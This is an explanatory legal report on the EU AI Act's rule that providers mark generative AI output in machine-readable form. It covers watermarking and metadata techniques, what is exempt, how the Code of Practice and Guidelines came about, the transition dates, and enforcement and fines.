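# The EU rule that AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark

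## What does the rule require, and where did it come from?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 50(2) requires companies that offer generative AI systems in the EU to put a machine-readable mark on the systems' output. A mark is a signal in or attached to content that software can read to identify the content as AI-generated or manipulated. The rule covers images, audio, video and text. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems that were on the market before August since 2 December 2026.

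When someone asks a chatbot for a picture, the company behind the chatbot must now make sure that the picture carries a machine-readable mark. The rule doesn't require a visible caption, logo or icon. The company must also offer a way to read the mark, so that a friend who receives the picture, or a newsroom that wants to print it, can check whether it came from an AI system.

### The wording of Article 50(2)

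The paragraph has three sentences, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces from the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The first requires outputs to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains both duties in its guidelines on Article 50 (the Guidelines), which form the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). A mark is machine-readable if software can easily identify, recognise and extract it without human help. An output is detectable if the people who may come across it have access to a means of detection that gives a result humans can read. A company therefore breaks the rule if it marks every picture but gives nobody a way to read the marks.

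The next sentence sets four quality requirements for the technical solution, meaning the marking technique and its means of detection together. The European Commission's Guidelines define them as follows. An effective solution detects its own marks, so people can tell the system's output from other content. A reliable solution does this accurately under normal conditions, across the full variety of content the system produces. A robust solution stays just as accurate after the content has changed, whether through everyday alterations or deliberate attacks on the mark. Interoperable solutions from different companies work together, so a person can detect AI content whichever company's technique marked it.

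Companies must meet these requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the limits of each type of content, the costs, and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a small firm cannot use a lack of engineers as an excuse. No firm has to use a technique that nobody has yet developed or brought to market. The state of the art means accepted good practice, which may lag behind the latest experimental research, and companies must keep up as it changes. Article 50(2) sets no threshold, such as a share of marks that must survive editing, so how much it requires depends heavily on what the techniques can do.

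The last sentence lists the exceptions, which mainly cover standard editing, changes that do not substantially alter the user's input, and some law enforcement uses.

### Who owes what

Suppose a company sells access to an image generator under its own name. An advertiser uses it to make a picture of a famous actor wearing a watch that the actor never wore, and runs the picture as an ad in the EU. The company is the provider, which means a person or organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. The advertiser is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority and for more than purely personal purposes.

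The picture is a deepfake. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the Act's definition of a deepfake as an image, recording or video, made or altered by AI, that resembles an existing person, thing, place, organisation or event and that people are likely to mistake for authentic or true. The provider must mark the file, and the advertiser must add a label that people can see or hear. According to the Commission, the hidden mark does not meet the advertiser's duty, because people must be able to perceive the label without any special tool. A visible logo does not meet the provider's duty either, though the provider may add one to help its customers.

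The provider's duty also does not depend on who uses the generator. A person who makes a deepfake of relatives for a private Christmas card does not have to label it under the AI Act, but the provider must still mark the picture. The European Commission gives this example in the Guidelines. If the watchmaker hires an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, the watchmaker is not a deployer.

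Article 50(2) binds providers of AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built on it. If an image generator runs on another firm's model, the company that offers the generator must still ensure that its output is marked. It may rely on marking built into the model, but it remains responsible for the result. The European Commission encourages model makers to build in marking, though Article 50 does not require it. A company that modifies another firm's system, for example by training it on new data, and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system.

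Marking is one of four duties in Article 50:

| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | A system that interacts directly with people, such as a chatbot | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI |
| 50(2) | Provider | A system that generates or manipulates images, audio, video or text | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable |
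| 50(3) | Deployer | A system that infers emotions, or sorts people into categories, from biometric data | Inform the people exposed to it |
| 50(4) | Deployer | A deepfake, or text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content |

Several duties can apply to one product. A chatbot that generates images falls under both Article 50(1) and 50(2), and a business that publishes a deepfake made with it falls under 50(4). This report focuses on Article 50(2) and discusses the other paragraphs only where they relate to it.

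### The purpose of the rule

The reasons for Article 50 are in recitals 132 to 136. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. The European Commission summarises the aim as reducing impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud, and limiting the harm that AI content may do to democratic processes and to trust in society. Recital 133 deals most directly with marking. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it links those risks to the fast pace of the technology and to the need for new ways of tracing where information comes from. DATUREX's *Recital 135* reproduces the recital of that number, which adds the aim of making detection accessible so that the public can "effectively distinguish AI-generated content". Recital 136 connects the marks to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A large platform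 that can read the marks can also put its own labels on what it shows.

A mark serves only part of this purpose. It indicates how content was made, not whether it is true. An accurate diagram drawn by a chatbot carries a mark, while a genuine photograph with a false caption does not. Marking unlawful content also does not make it lawful. The mark is not meant to identify the user, and in the Guidelines the European Commission tells providers not to process information about the content's creator for marking and detection.

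### Metadata, watermarks and detectors

The AI Act does not prescribe a particular technique. Recital 133, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists options including watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods for proving where content came from, logging (the provider keeps a record of its outputs) and fingerprints (short codes computed from content for later comparison). Metadata and watermarks have become the two main techniques.

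Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. A provider can add an entry recording that the content is AI-generated, but anyone could edit or forge a plain entry. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the voluntary code that accompanies the rule (the Code), therefore requires a digital signature. The provider's software computes the signature with a private key that only the provider holds. Other software can then check it against the provider's public certificate, and the check fails if someone has tampered with the signed information. Signed metadata is hard to falsify but easy to lose. A screenshot copies a picture without its metadata, and plain text pasted into a message has no file to hold any.

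A watermark is part of the content itself. In a picture it may consist of tiny changes to the pixels, and in text of a slight bias in the choice of words. People do not notice it, but software designed to look for the pattern can find it. The provider can add the watermark during generation or afterward. In everyday speech a watermark can also be a visible logo, and *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) lists logos among the visible methods of marking. Bontcheva and colleagues ask for an imperceptible watermark to back up the metadata, because a watermark is much harder to separate from the content than metadata is.

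A detector is software that looks for a mark and reports the result. Checking signed metadata gives close to a yes-or-no answer, because a signature is either valid or not. A watermark detector usually scores how well the content fits the expected pattern and reports a mark if the score passes a threshold. Forensic detectors need no mark and look for traces that generation leaves in the content. The Code makes them optional, and *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that they do not yet count as reliable enough.

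Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The true-positive rate is the share of marked content that the detector finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked content that it wrongly reports as marked. Raising the detection threshold lowers both rates, so a provider that wants fewer false alarms has to accept more missed marks. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 pictures, of which 500 carry a watermark, with a detector that has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector finds 475 of the marked pictures but also flags 95 of the 9,500 unmarked ones, so one in six of its reports is wrong. The share of wrong reports grows as marked content becomes rarer.

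A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the picture may come from a camera or from a system whose provider ignored the rule, or someone may have removed the mark.

### Which texts bind

The AI Act leaves open both the marking technique and the required quality, so much depends on the documents around it, which differ in legal force. The Act is binding, and so is the Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which amended it in July 2026 and gave older systems until December to comply. The Guidelines interpret the Act, but the European Commission acknowledges in them that they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 50(2) means.

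Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information covered by the four duties "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". The meaning is plain for a visible label. For an invisible mark, the European Commission takes "first exposure" to be the moment when a person opens the detection tool to verify the content. This reading makes invisible marks compatible with Article 50(5), but it is something of a stretch, because someone who never checks a picture has still seen it without learning its origin. The Court could take a stricter view.

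In the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the Commission approved only the content of the Guidelines and postponed formal adoption until all language versions were ready. They would apply only from formal adoption, but providers could read the Commission's interpretation before the rule took effect on 2 August. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes the Guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

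The Code is voluntary. Companies and other bodies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, while providers that don't sign have to show that their own measures are adequate. Bontcheva and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and Garina points out that the authorities still make the final assessment. In the Code, "will" introduces measures that signatories must carry out, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce optional ones. Bontcheva and colleagues describe the "will" measures as necessary for a signatory to comply with Article 50(2) itself, which is in some tension with the fact that a company that has not signed can satisfy the same article by other means. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a set of questions and answers, nevertheless says that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act.

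### How the Code came about

Article 50(7) requires the Commission to encourage codes of practice on marking and labelling, and lets it impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate. The Commission's AI Office launched the drafting in September 2025 and appointed six independent experts to lead it. Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess led the section on providers, and Anja Bechmann, Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan led the one on deployers. More than 180 participants contributed, including companies that the rule would bind, developers of marking tools, academics and civil society groups. The first workshop took place on 17 November, according to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025).

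The first draft of the Code of Practice came out on 17 December 2025. Comments were open until 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on first draft Code of Practice*. The second draft followed on 5 March. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) reports that the experts cut and merged several measures. They settled on two layers of marking, secured metadata and a watermark, and made fingerprinting and logging optional. For deployers, they dropped a proposed distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted content.

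After another round of comments, the Commission published the final Code on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the rule began to apply (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then had to decide whether the Code was good enough to serve as proof of compliance. They found it adequate, according to the Commission's page on the Code. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years.

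## Which systems and outputs must be marked?

Article 50(2) names four types of content and three exceptions but defines almost none of its terms. Providers therefore depend on the Guidelines, in full the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which set four conditions. The duty applies only if all of them hold:

1. The product is an AI system.
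2. It can generate or manipulate synthetic content.
3. The content is text, an image, audio or video.
4. No exception applies.

A traditional out-of-office email fails the first condition, because a simple rule sends it. An app that only ranks existing songs for a playlist fails the second. A tool that drafts product descriptions for online shops meets the first three, so its provider must mark the descriptions unless an exception applies.

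The duty applies whatever the system's size or versatility, so it covers a tool that only imitates voices as well as a chatbot that writes, draws and speaks. It can also apply to firms that have never trained a model. Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird, writing in Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice*, contrasts two ways of using another company's model. A firm that puts a thin interface on a finished chatbot has developed no new system and is only a deployer. A firm that builds a workflow with its own purpose, using the model as one step among several, has probably developed its own system, which would make it the provider even if only its own staff use the tool. Most products fall between these two, and their makers have to judge case by case.

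The phrase "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content" left some doubt about whether the duty covers systems that only alter existing material. Meding and Sorge (2024) concluded in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* that it does, because the same sentence also mentions manipulated output. The European Commission agrees. It also counts content that mixes human and AI material, such as a family photograph to which a tool has added an absent relative.

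### Text, images, audio and video

The list of four types is exhaustive, and the European Commission defines each by what people can perceive. Text is characters or numbers in a particular order that people can read and understand, so a table of numbers can count as text. An image is a static representation that people can see. Audio is a signal that changes over time and that people can hear, such as speech or music. Video is a sequence of images over time. If a video has a soundtrack, the provider must mark both the images and the sound.

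Virtual and augmented reality count as video because they consist of images that change over time. The finished asset needs a mark, but the 3D meshes and point clouds used to build it do not. The rule also covers a digital twin (a virtual replica of a person, object or system) if an AI system generates it as audio, image, video or text.

AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, and only some of their outputs must be marked. If an agent writes to a hotel manager to ask for a late check-out, the message must carry a mark. The agent's clicks on the booking site don't need one, since nobody is meant to perceive them, and neither do intermediate steps such as its reasoning. The Commission does not address whether reasoning must be marked when a chatbot displays it to users, who can then read it like any other text.

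### Outputs outside the duty

Marks exist to help people recognise AI content. The European Commission infers that the duty does not extend to content that is unrelated to that aim and that no person is meant to interpret, verify or act on. It lists four kinds of output in particular:

- very short outputs, such as single words, image captions, button labels, icons and alt-text (the descriptions of pictures that screen readers speak aloud);
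- source code;
- messages between machines that software processes without any person seeing them;
- intermediate steps in closed production workflows, for example in film, animation, games or advertising.

A studio can pass unmarked AI sketches between its departments, but any AI-generated content in the final product, such as scenes in the finished film, must be marked. Recordings of data, such as smart meter readings, also fall outside the marking duty. So do systems that extract and structure data for internal analysis, as long as they do not summarise it.

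The Commission's reasoning does not explain the whole list, because people do read captions and alt-text, and a false caption can mislead them. The Commission also sets no maximum length for a short output. The Code sets one only for watermarking free-form text (plain text with no file around it). *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) reports that signatories must watermark such text only if it is longer than 200 tokens (words or word fragments), which is roughly 150 English words. A signatory therefore need not watermark an 80-word AI-written restaurant review, although that is hardly a "short sequence" of letters.

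Training data is also difficult to place. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), writing in *Transparency as Architecture* before the Guidelines appeared, read Article 50(2) as covering synthetic datasets. They saw a conflict, because a model trained on watermarked pictures may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the content. They proposed keeping two versions of each dataset, one for people and one for training. Under the Guidelines, a dataset would seem to qualify as communication between machines if it goes into training without anyone looking at it, but not if human annotators work through it.

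### Outputs that the Commission excuses

Belitz distinguishes the outputs above, which lie outside the duty, from others that fall within it but that the Commission excuses because marking would be infeasible or disproportionate. The main example is internal business output. It can go unmarked only if it meets three conditions together:

1. It is strictly technical, such as an engineering design or maintenance instructions.
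2. Only a limited, predefined group of people, acting professionally within the provider's and deployer's organisations, is meant to see it.
3. Nobody intends to share it outside the company or make it usable by outsiders, and safeguards such as access controls prevent foreseeable misuse.

Repair instructions that a factory's AI system writes for the factory's own technicians can meet all three conditions for the exemption. A staff newsletter from the same system is not technical, so it needs a mark. The instructions also need a mark if the factory intends to send them to customers. The exemption does not cover systems for consumers or the general public. The European Commission published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) on 8 May and consulted on it. In response, the software industry association BSA (2026) asked for exemptions for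 certain business and professional uses, but the final version keeps the exemption narrow.

Some real-time content, for example in video games and virtual reality, can also go unmarked. This exemption applies only if people consume the content immediately, nobody records, stores or spreads it, marking is technically infeasible, and the people exposed know that the content comes from AI. Players often record and stream their games, so a provider that relies on this exemption needs some reason to believe that the content stays in the session. AI output sealed inside a physical product, such as a car's navigation system, faces lighter marking requirements but is not fully exempt.

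### Source code

The European Commission defines source code broadly, as anything in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or execute. Source code can include comments in ordinary language if they form an integral part of the code. If a chatbot's answer combines a program with paragraphs that explain it, those paragraphs are still text. HTML is a markup language, but an AI-generated news article does not become source code when its publisher puts it on a web page. The sensible reading is that the exclusion covers the markup and not the words that visitors read.

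The exclusion of code has a weak legal basis. Article 50(2) covers "text" and makes no exception for code. Code even fits the Commission's own definition of text, since programmers read and understand it. The exclusion therefore rests on the rule's purpose. Code is mainly for computers, and people are unlikely to take it for evidence of an event or for someone's opinion. The law firm William Fry explains the exclusion by describing code as a technical output. These arguments are reasonable, but the Guidelines are non-binding and, as Delbianco and colleagues point out, leave the Regulation itself unchanged.

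Some scholars write as though the duty covers code. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, Edwards (2026) asks whether providers can comply with Article 50 when text watermarks fail so easily, and one of her examples is computer code, which often requires exact wording. She does not argue whether the duty legally covers code, but her observation suggests that a court could instead hold that code is text and that providers must mark it only as far as technically feasible. A provider would then have to show what is feasible for its own system, whereas under the Guidelines it need not consider feasibility for code.

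### Standard editing and minor alterations

Two of the three exceptions in Article 50(2) concern editing. Output needs no mark to the extent that the system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Meding and Sorge objected in 2024 that the Act defines neither standard editing nor substantial alteration. They asked whether any change in the pixels counted as substantial or only a change that people could see.

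The European Commission says a change should be judged by its effect on the content's meaning, style or intent. Standard editing prepares existing content for publication without creating anything new, for instance by correcting grammar or adjusting the format. An alteration is substantial if the system has significantly manipulated the input or its meaning. This must be assessed case by case, taking into account the format and type of media as well.

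The exceptions apply to each output separately. If one person asks a chatbot to correct the commas in a letter and another asks it for an essay, only the essay needs a mark. The provider must either build a system that can tell the two requests apart or mark everything. Edwards notes that providers may still mark exempt outputs. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Can copyright law benefit from the marking requirement of the AI Act?*, the unclear thresholds had already led to practical advice to mark all outputs. Marking everything is safer for the provider, but Edwards describes complaints from people who use Anthropic's Claude models for part of their writing and fear that the mark will make readers think AI wrote all of it.

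The Commission's examples are easiest to judge in pairs.

Spellchecking is exempt, and so is "minor stylistic polishing" that doesn't change the substance, meaning or style. A paraphrase that changes style, structure and meaning needs a mark. Many requests fall in between, such as when a user asks a chatbot to make a paragraph flow better and it rewrites every sentence without changing the point. The result probably needs a mark, because under the Commission's general definition a material change of style alone goes beyond standard editing. But the paraphrase example mentions style, structure and meaning together, so a provider could argue that a change of style alone isn't enough.

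AI translations of text don't need a mark, but AI summaries do. The distinction is understandable, because a translation replaces every word but is supposed to keep the meaning, while a summary leaves things out and can shift the emphasis. However, the exemption creates a loophole. Someone can paraphrase a text by having it translated into French and back, and neither step requires a mark. Translation can also strip an existing mark. Edwards expects text watermarks to hold up poorly under translation, and the provider of the translation tool has no duty to add a new one, so an AI-generated article can reach readers in another language unmarked without any provider breaking the rule.

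The exemption is also limited to text. A dubbed film in which an AI system speaks the translated lines in the actor's voice needs a mark, because the European Commission requires one for realistic speech in a specific person's voice. The Commission makes an exception for assistive technology, so a person who has lost the ability to speak can use a synthetic copy of their voice without a mark, since the system only conveys what the person wants to say.

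Fact-checking tools comment on a text instead of editing it. Schmitt and colleagues argue that they cannot rely on the editing exception because they assess whether claims are true. The final Guidelines support this view because they treat a verdict with reasons as new content.

Replacing a face in a photograph requires a mark, but blurring it does not. Blurring hides information without adding anything false, and viewers can usually see it. Backgrounds are harder to classify. The Commission exempts "deleting and obscuring backgrounds" but requires a mark when a tool removes people or objects in a way that changes the meaning. Deleting the background of a politician's portrait fits both descriptions if that background showed a protest.

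Colouring a black-and-white photograph is exempt, but altering a person's skin colour requires a mark. These rules conflict when a system colours a portrait, because it has to choose a skin tone that the original did not record. It may choose wrongly, and viewers cannot tell. A provider could argue that this alters nothing because the original had no colour, but the effect on the person pictured may be the same as that of an alteration.

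Meding and Sorge's examples from phones and photo software show what the Guidelines have settled and what they have not:

- Removing dust spots is exempt, and slimming a person's body requires a mark. The Commission lists both cases.
- Google's Best Take feature swaps faces between shots of the same group, so that everyone smiles with open eyes. The Commission lists face replacement among the changes that require a mark. It may not have had this case in mind, since each face belongs to the right person and comes from the same series of photos.
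- Some Samsung phones add the texture of the moon to blurry photographs of it. Sharpening for clarity is exempt, but this feature adds detail that the camera did not capture.
- Adobe Photoshop can extend a picture beyond its edges with generative AI. The Commission exempts "pixel filling for aspect ratio adaptation", although it also defines standard editing as creating no new content. It does not limit how large the added area may be.

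A broader objection is that the test depends on how content was made, not on whether it deceives. Paul Friedl's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) criticises Article 50(2) for applying uniformly, regardless of risk, and argues that it is more important to determine which AI content is genuinely deceptive. The Guidelines take only limited account of risk, through the editing test and the exemption for internal business output. An AI-generated picture of a dragon still needs a mark, even though no adult would mistake it for a photograph.

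### Law enforcement and research

The third exception in Article 50(2) covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. The European Commission gives the example of an AI undercover agent, which would be of little use if suspects could check its messages for a mark. The authorising law, whether EU or national, must specify the purposes and circumstances of the use and protect the rights of third parties, but it doesn't have to name a particular system. Police forces and other public authorities can use the exception, but only for the authorised purpose. If a police force also uses an authorised image generator to make recruitment posters, the posters still need marks.

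The AI Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, along with their outputs. Researchers who build a talking AI system to test whether people can tell it from a human do not have to mark its speech until they offer the system to the public. Testing before a product launch is also exempt, unless it takes place under real-world conditions. A free and open-source licence does not exempt a generative system.

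### Personal use

The exclusion for personal use covers only the user, so the provider must still mark the Christmas-card deepfake. The European Commission interprets personal use broadly, to include deepfakes that people share on social media in a personal capacity, as long as they do not regularly earn money from the activity or act in a professional role. The May draft was stricter about posts that might influence public debate. Someone who publicly shared a deepfake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy would have had to label it. The final text drops this example. Such a post now needs no visible label under the AI Act, so the provider's invisible mark is the only disclosure the Act requires. Other laws may still apply.

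### Providers outside the EU

A company that offers a generative system in the EU must comply, wherever it is based. The AI Act also applies to a company that does not offer its system in the EU if people use the output there. Read literally, this could bind almost any provider in the world, since pictures cross borders easily. The final Guidelines therefore add that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not be enough on its own for the Act to apply.

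Suppose a company in Brazil offers an image generator only to Brazilian customers. If a customer posts a picture that people in Portugal see, that alone does not require the company to mark its output. But if the company supplies pictures for a Portuguese advertising campaign, it can foresee their use in the EU, so the duty applies. The Commission adds that authorities may treat unmarked output as non-compliant even when the company had no duty to mark it.

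### What changed between the draft and the final text

The law firm Reed Smith describes the expansion of the exclusions between the May draft and the final Guidelines as significant. The main differences that affect marking are as follows:

| Output or use | May draft | Final Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of text | Needs a mark | Exempt |
| Blurring faces, deleting backgrounds | Needs a mark | Exempt |
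| Colouring a black-and-white picture | Needs a mark | Exempt |
| Source code | Excluded in two words, without a definition | Excluded, with a broad definition that can include comments |
| Very short outputs | Excluded, without examples | Excluded, with examples such as captions and alt-text |
| An agent's intermediate reasoning | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Real-time content that nobody stores | Exempt if people know it comes from AI | Exempt only if marking is also technically infeasible |
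| Crime-fighting systems | Exception can extend to private companies, such as banks | Exception mentions only public authorities |

Most of the changes relieve providers, but the last two narrow exemptions. The Commission reversed its position on translation, blurring and colouring within eleven weeks, based on the same words in Article 50(2). Its general definitions of standard editing and substantial alteration barely changed, and only the examples moved from one list to the other. A provider of a translation tool can cite the final list if an authority asks why its output carries no mark, but a court relying only on the Act's wording could justifiably rule either way.

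## From when does the rule bind, and who enforces it?

The whole of Article 50 of the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, makes an exception only to the marking rule, Article 50(2). Its new Article 111(4) gives providers of generative systems "placed on the market before 2 August 2026" until 2 December 2026 to comply with that rule.

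A provider places a system on the market when it first offers the system in the EU, so launches elsewhere don't count. If a company launched an image generator in the US in 2025 and in the EU in October 2026, it had no transition period and had to mark pictures from its first day there.

Since 2 December 2026, the duty has been the same for old and new systems. The two dates still matter for what providers did that autumn, because the AI Office can pursue an infringement for up to five years.

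### How the transition was negotiated

The transition began as a small part of a package to simplify the AI Act. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*. It would have given existing systems six months, until 2 February 2027. (The Code sets the same date as its deadline for interoperability.) Parliament wanted three months, until 2 November 2026, and adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. On 7 May, negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on four months.

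The negotiators had hoped to finish in late April. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they were delayed by a dispute over Annex I, the AI Act's list of EU product safety laws. The dispute did not concern marking, but the delay mattered to providers of generative systems because, without an amendment in force by 2 August, the marking duty would have applied to all of them that day. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. In April, providers had to plan for a start date anywhere from August to the following February.

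In recital 38, the European Union's lawmakers explain the delay by saying that providers needed time to adapt their practices "without disrupting the market". The publication dates support this explanation. The final Code came out on 10 June and the Guidelines on 20 July, so a provider that waited for either had little time to choose a technique, build it into a running product and set up a means of detection.

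On the other hand, Article 50(2) had been law since 2024, and providers could have started work from its text. The delay also covered systems already in use, which made the August date matter much less in practice. A provider can't add marks to pictures that have already spread, so whatever those systems produced in the extra four months will mostly stay unmarked.

The marking rule was still delayed much less than the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for some systems and 12 for others, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

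### Which date applies to which system

The European Commission states that the provider of a chatbot launched in the EU in 2025 must comply with the marking duty only from 2 December 2026. Answers that the chatbot generated in September 2026 can therefore stay unmarked.

The transition doesn't cover the other duties in Article 50. The provider of a chatbot that also generates pictures had to make sure from 2 August that people knew they were talking to an AI system, but had until December to mark the pictures. Deployers had no extra time. An advertiser that used an older generator to make a deepfake in September had to label it visibly, even though the generator's provider could lawfully deliver the file without a machine-readable mark.

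A picture generated in July 2026 needs no mark, whenever someone publishes it, because the European Commission doesn't require retroactive marking of output from before 2 August. Deepfakes generated before that date don't need visible labels either. The Commission encourages labelling them, but it doesn't expect anyone to search whole archives or reprint packaging. The duty to label text on matters of public interest depends on when the text is published, so a deployer that generated an article in July and published it in September had to label it, unless an exception applied.

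The start date is less clear for systems that a company builds for its own use. EU product law distinguishes placing a system on the market from putting it into service, which includes a company's first use of a system it built for itself. Article 111(4) mentions only systems "placed on the market", while the neighbouring paragraph on high-risk systems mentions both. On a literal reading, a bank that put its own in-house text generator into service in 2025 had to mark the output from 2 August. The Commission's Guidelines extend the transition to systems put into service before that date. This goes beyond the text, but it is sensible, since it would be odd for a company that sells a system to millions of people to get more time than one that uses its own.

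Some generative systems are also high-risk, for example one that screens job applicants and writes to them. The European Commission applies the two sets of rules separately, so the provider of such a system can wait until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements but can't postpone marking until then.

### When an update makes a new system

Article 111(4) doesn't settle whether giving the 2025 chatbot a new model in September 2026 would make it a new system. If it would, the provider would have to mark the chatbot's output from the day of the update. Otherwise, the provider would have until December.

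The provider's best argument comes from the paragraph on high-risk systems, under which older systems lose their protection if they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Article 111(4) comes from the same amendment but has no such condition. A court could conclude that lawmakers left the condition out on purpose, and that a chatbot on the market before August kept its four-month grace period no matter how the provider changed the chatbot.

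But the lawmakers may simply have thought that the four-month transition needed no condition on changes, because it ends by itself. The protection for older high-risk systems has no general end date, so without such a condition a provider could rebuild its system completely and never have to comply. In that case, the absence of a condition from the four-month transition is weak evidence of what counts as the same system.

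One of the European Commission's examples partly supports the stricter view. In it, a firm retrains another provider's system and so becomes the provider of a new one. If new training data can be enough to make that system new, replacing the entire model looks like an even bigger change. However, the example also involves a new provider and a new name, and the Commission doesn't explain how much these matter. The Act's definition of a "substantial modification" helps little, because it is built around the assessment that high-risk systems go through before launch.

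A security patch hardly creates a new system, and a separate video generator launched in September is new even if its provider already had a chatbot. A new model behind an old product name is harder to classify. The wording slightly favours the provider, since the chatbot had been on the market since 2025, but the purpose of the transition favours treating the system as new. Recital 38 is about adapting existing products without disruption, and a company preparing a new model can plan the marking along with it. A cautious provider could avoid the problem by marking each new model's output from its release, and Anthropic chose to mark its new models.

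The Court of Justice may never have to settle this, because since 2 December the provider must mark the output under either reading. The question would arise only if an authority took action over unmarked output from the four months before that date.

### Who enforces the rule

Most enforcement falls to national market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check whether products on the market comply with EU law. The Commission's AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' own data protection authority, handle the rest. The division depends on who made the system and where it runs:

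| System | Authority |
|---|---|
| An image generator built on another company's model | National market surveillance authority |
| A chatbot whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model behind it | AI Office, with some exceptions |
| A picture tool built into a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

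A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is one that can perform many different tasks. The exceptions in the second row include systems in products covered by EU safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure or courts, and certain systems provided by police forces or banks.

The AI Office supervises the marking of some of the most widely used AI systems, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their chatbots on their own models. The European Commission describes the Office's role as limited. That is probably right about the number of providers it supervises, since many companies build on models they didn't develop, but it is misleading about the amount of content.

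The division can also put a single watermark under two authorities. If a start-up relies on marking built into a large company's model, a national authority supervises the start-up, while the AI Office supervises the large company's own chatbot. The two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same technique.

A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision of breaking the rule can't take the case itself. It can send the AI Office a request with reasons, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act. For systems built into very large platforms, the first step is to look at the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires.

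### Complaints and investigations

Anyone with grounds to believe that a provider has broken the rule may complain to a market surveillance authority. This includes companies and associations as well as individuals, and the European Commission says they need not be personally affected. A newspaper that keeps receiving unmarked AI pictures could complain, and so could a rival provider that has paid for marking.

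It is hard to base a complaint on an unmarked picture found online, because the picture doesn't show which system made it or whether someone removed a mark. A complaint would be stronger if the complainant generated some pictures with the system, ran them through the provider's own detection tool and reported how many it recognised.

The national authorities can also act without a complaint. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists access to providers' documentation, datasets and source code among the authorities' powers. They can demand corrections and impose penalties.

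Under the Omnibus, the AI Office may ask for information, order a provider to give access to its system and explain how it works, and inspect business premises in the EU. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement, it can open an investigation. The provider may then offer commitments, such as adding a watermark by a certain date. If the AI Office accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case without finding an infringement.

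Otherwise the AI Office must send the provider its preliminary findings before it decides. If it decides against the provider, it can order the provider to comply within a set period and can also impose a fine. If the provider still doesn't comply, the AI Office may impose daily payments of up to 5% of the provider's average daily income or turnover. For a company with a yearly turnover of €3.65 billion, that is up to €500,000 a day. The AI Office must publish such decisions, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines.

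### How high the fines can be

A provider that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million can be fined at most €120,000. The Omnibus extended this treatment to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown that category. The Guidelines mention the lower limit only for small and medium-sized firms, but unlike the Omnibus, they are not binding. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000.

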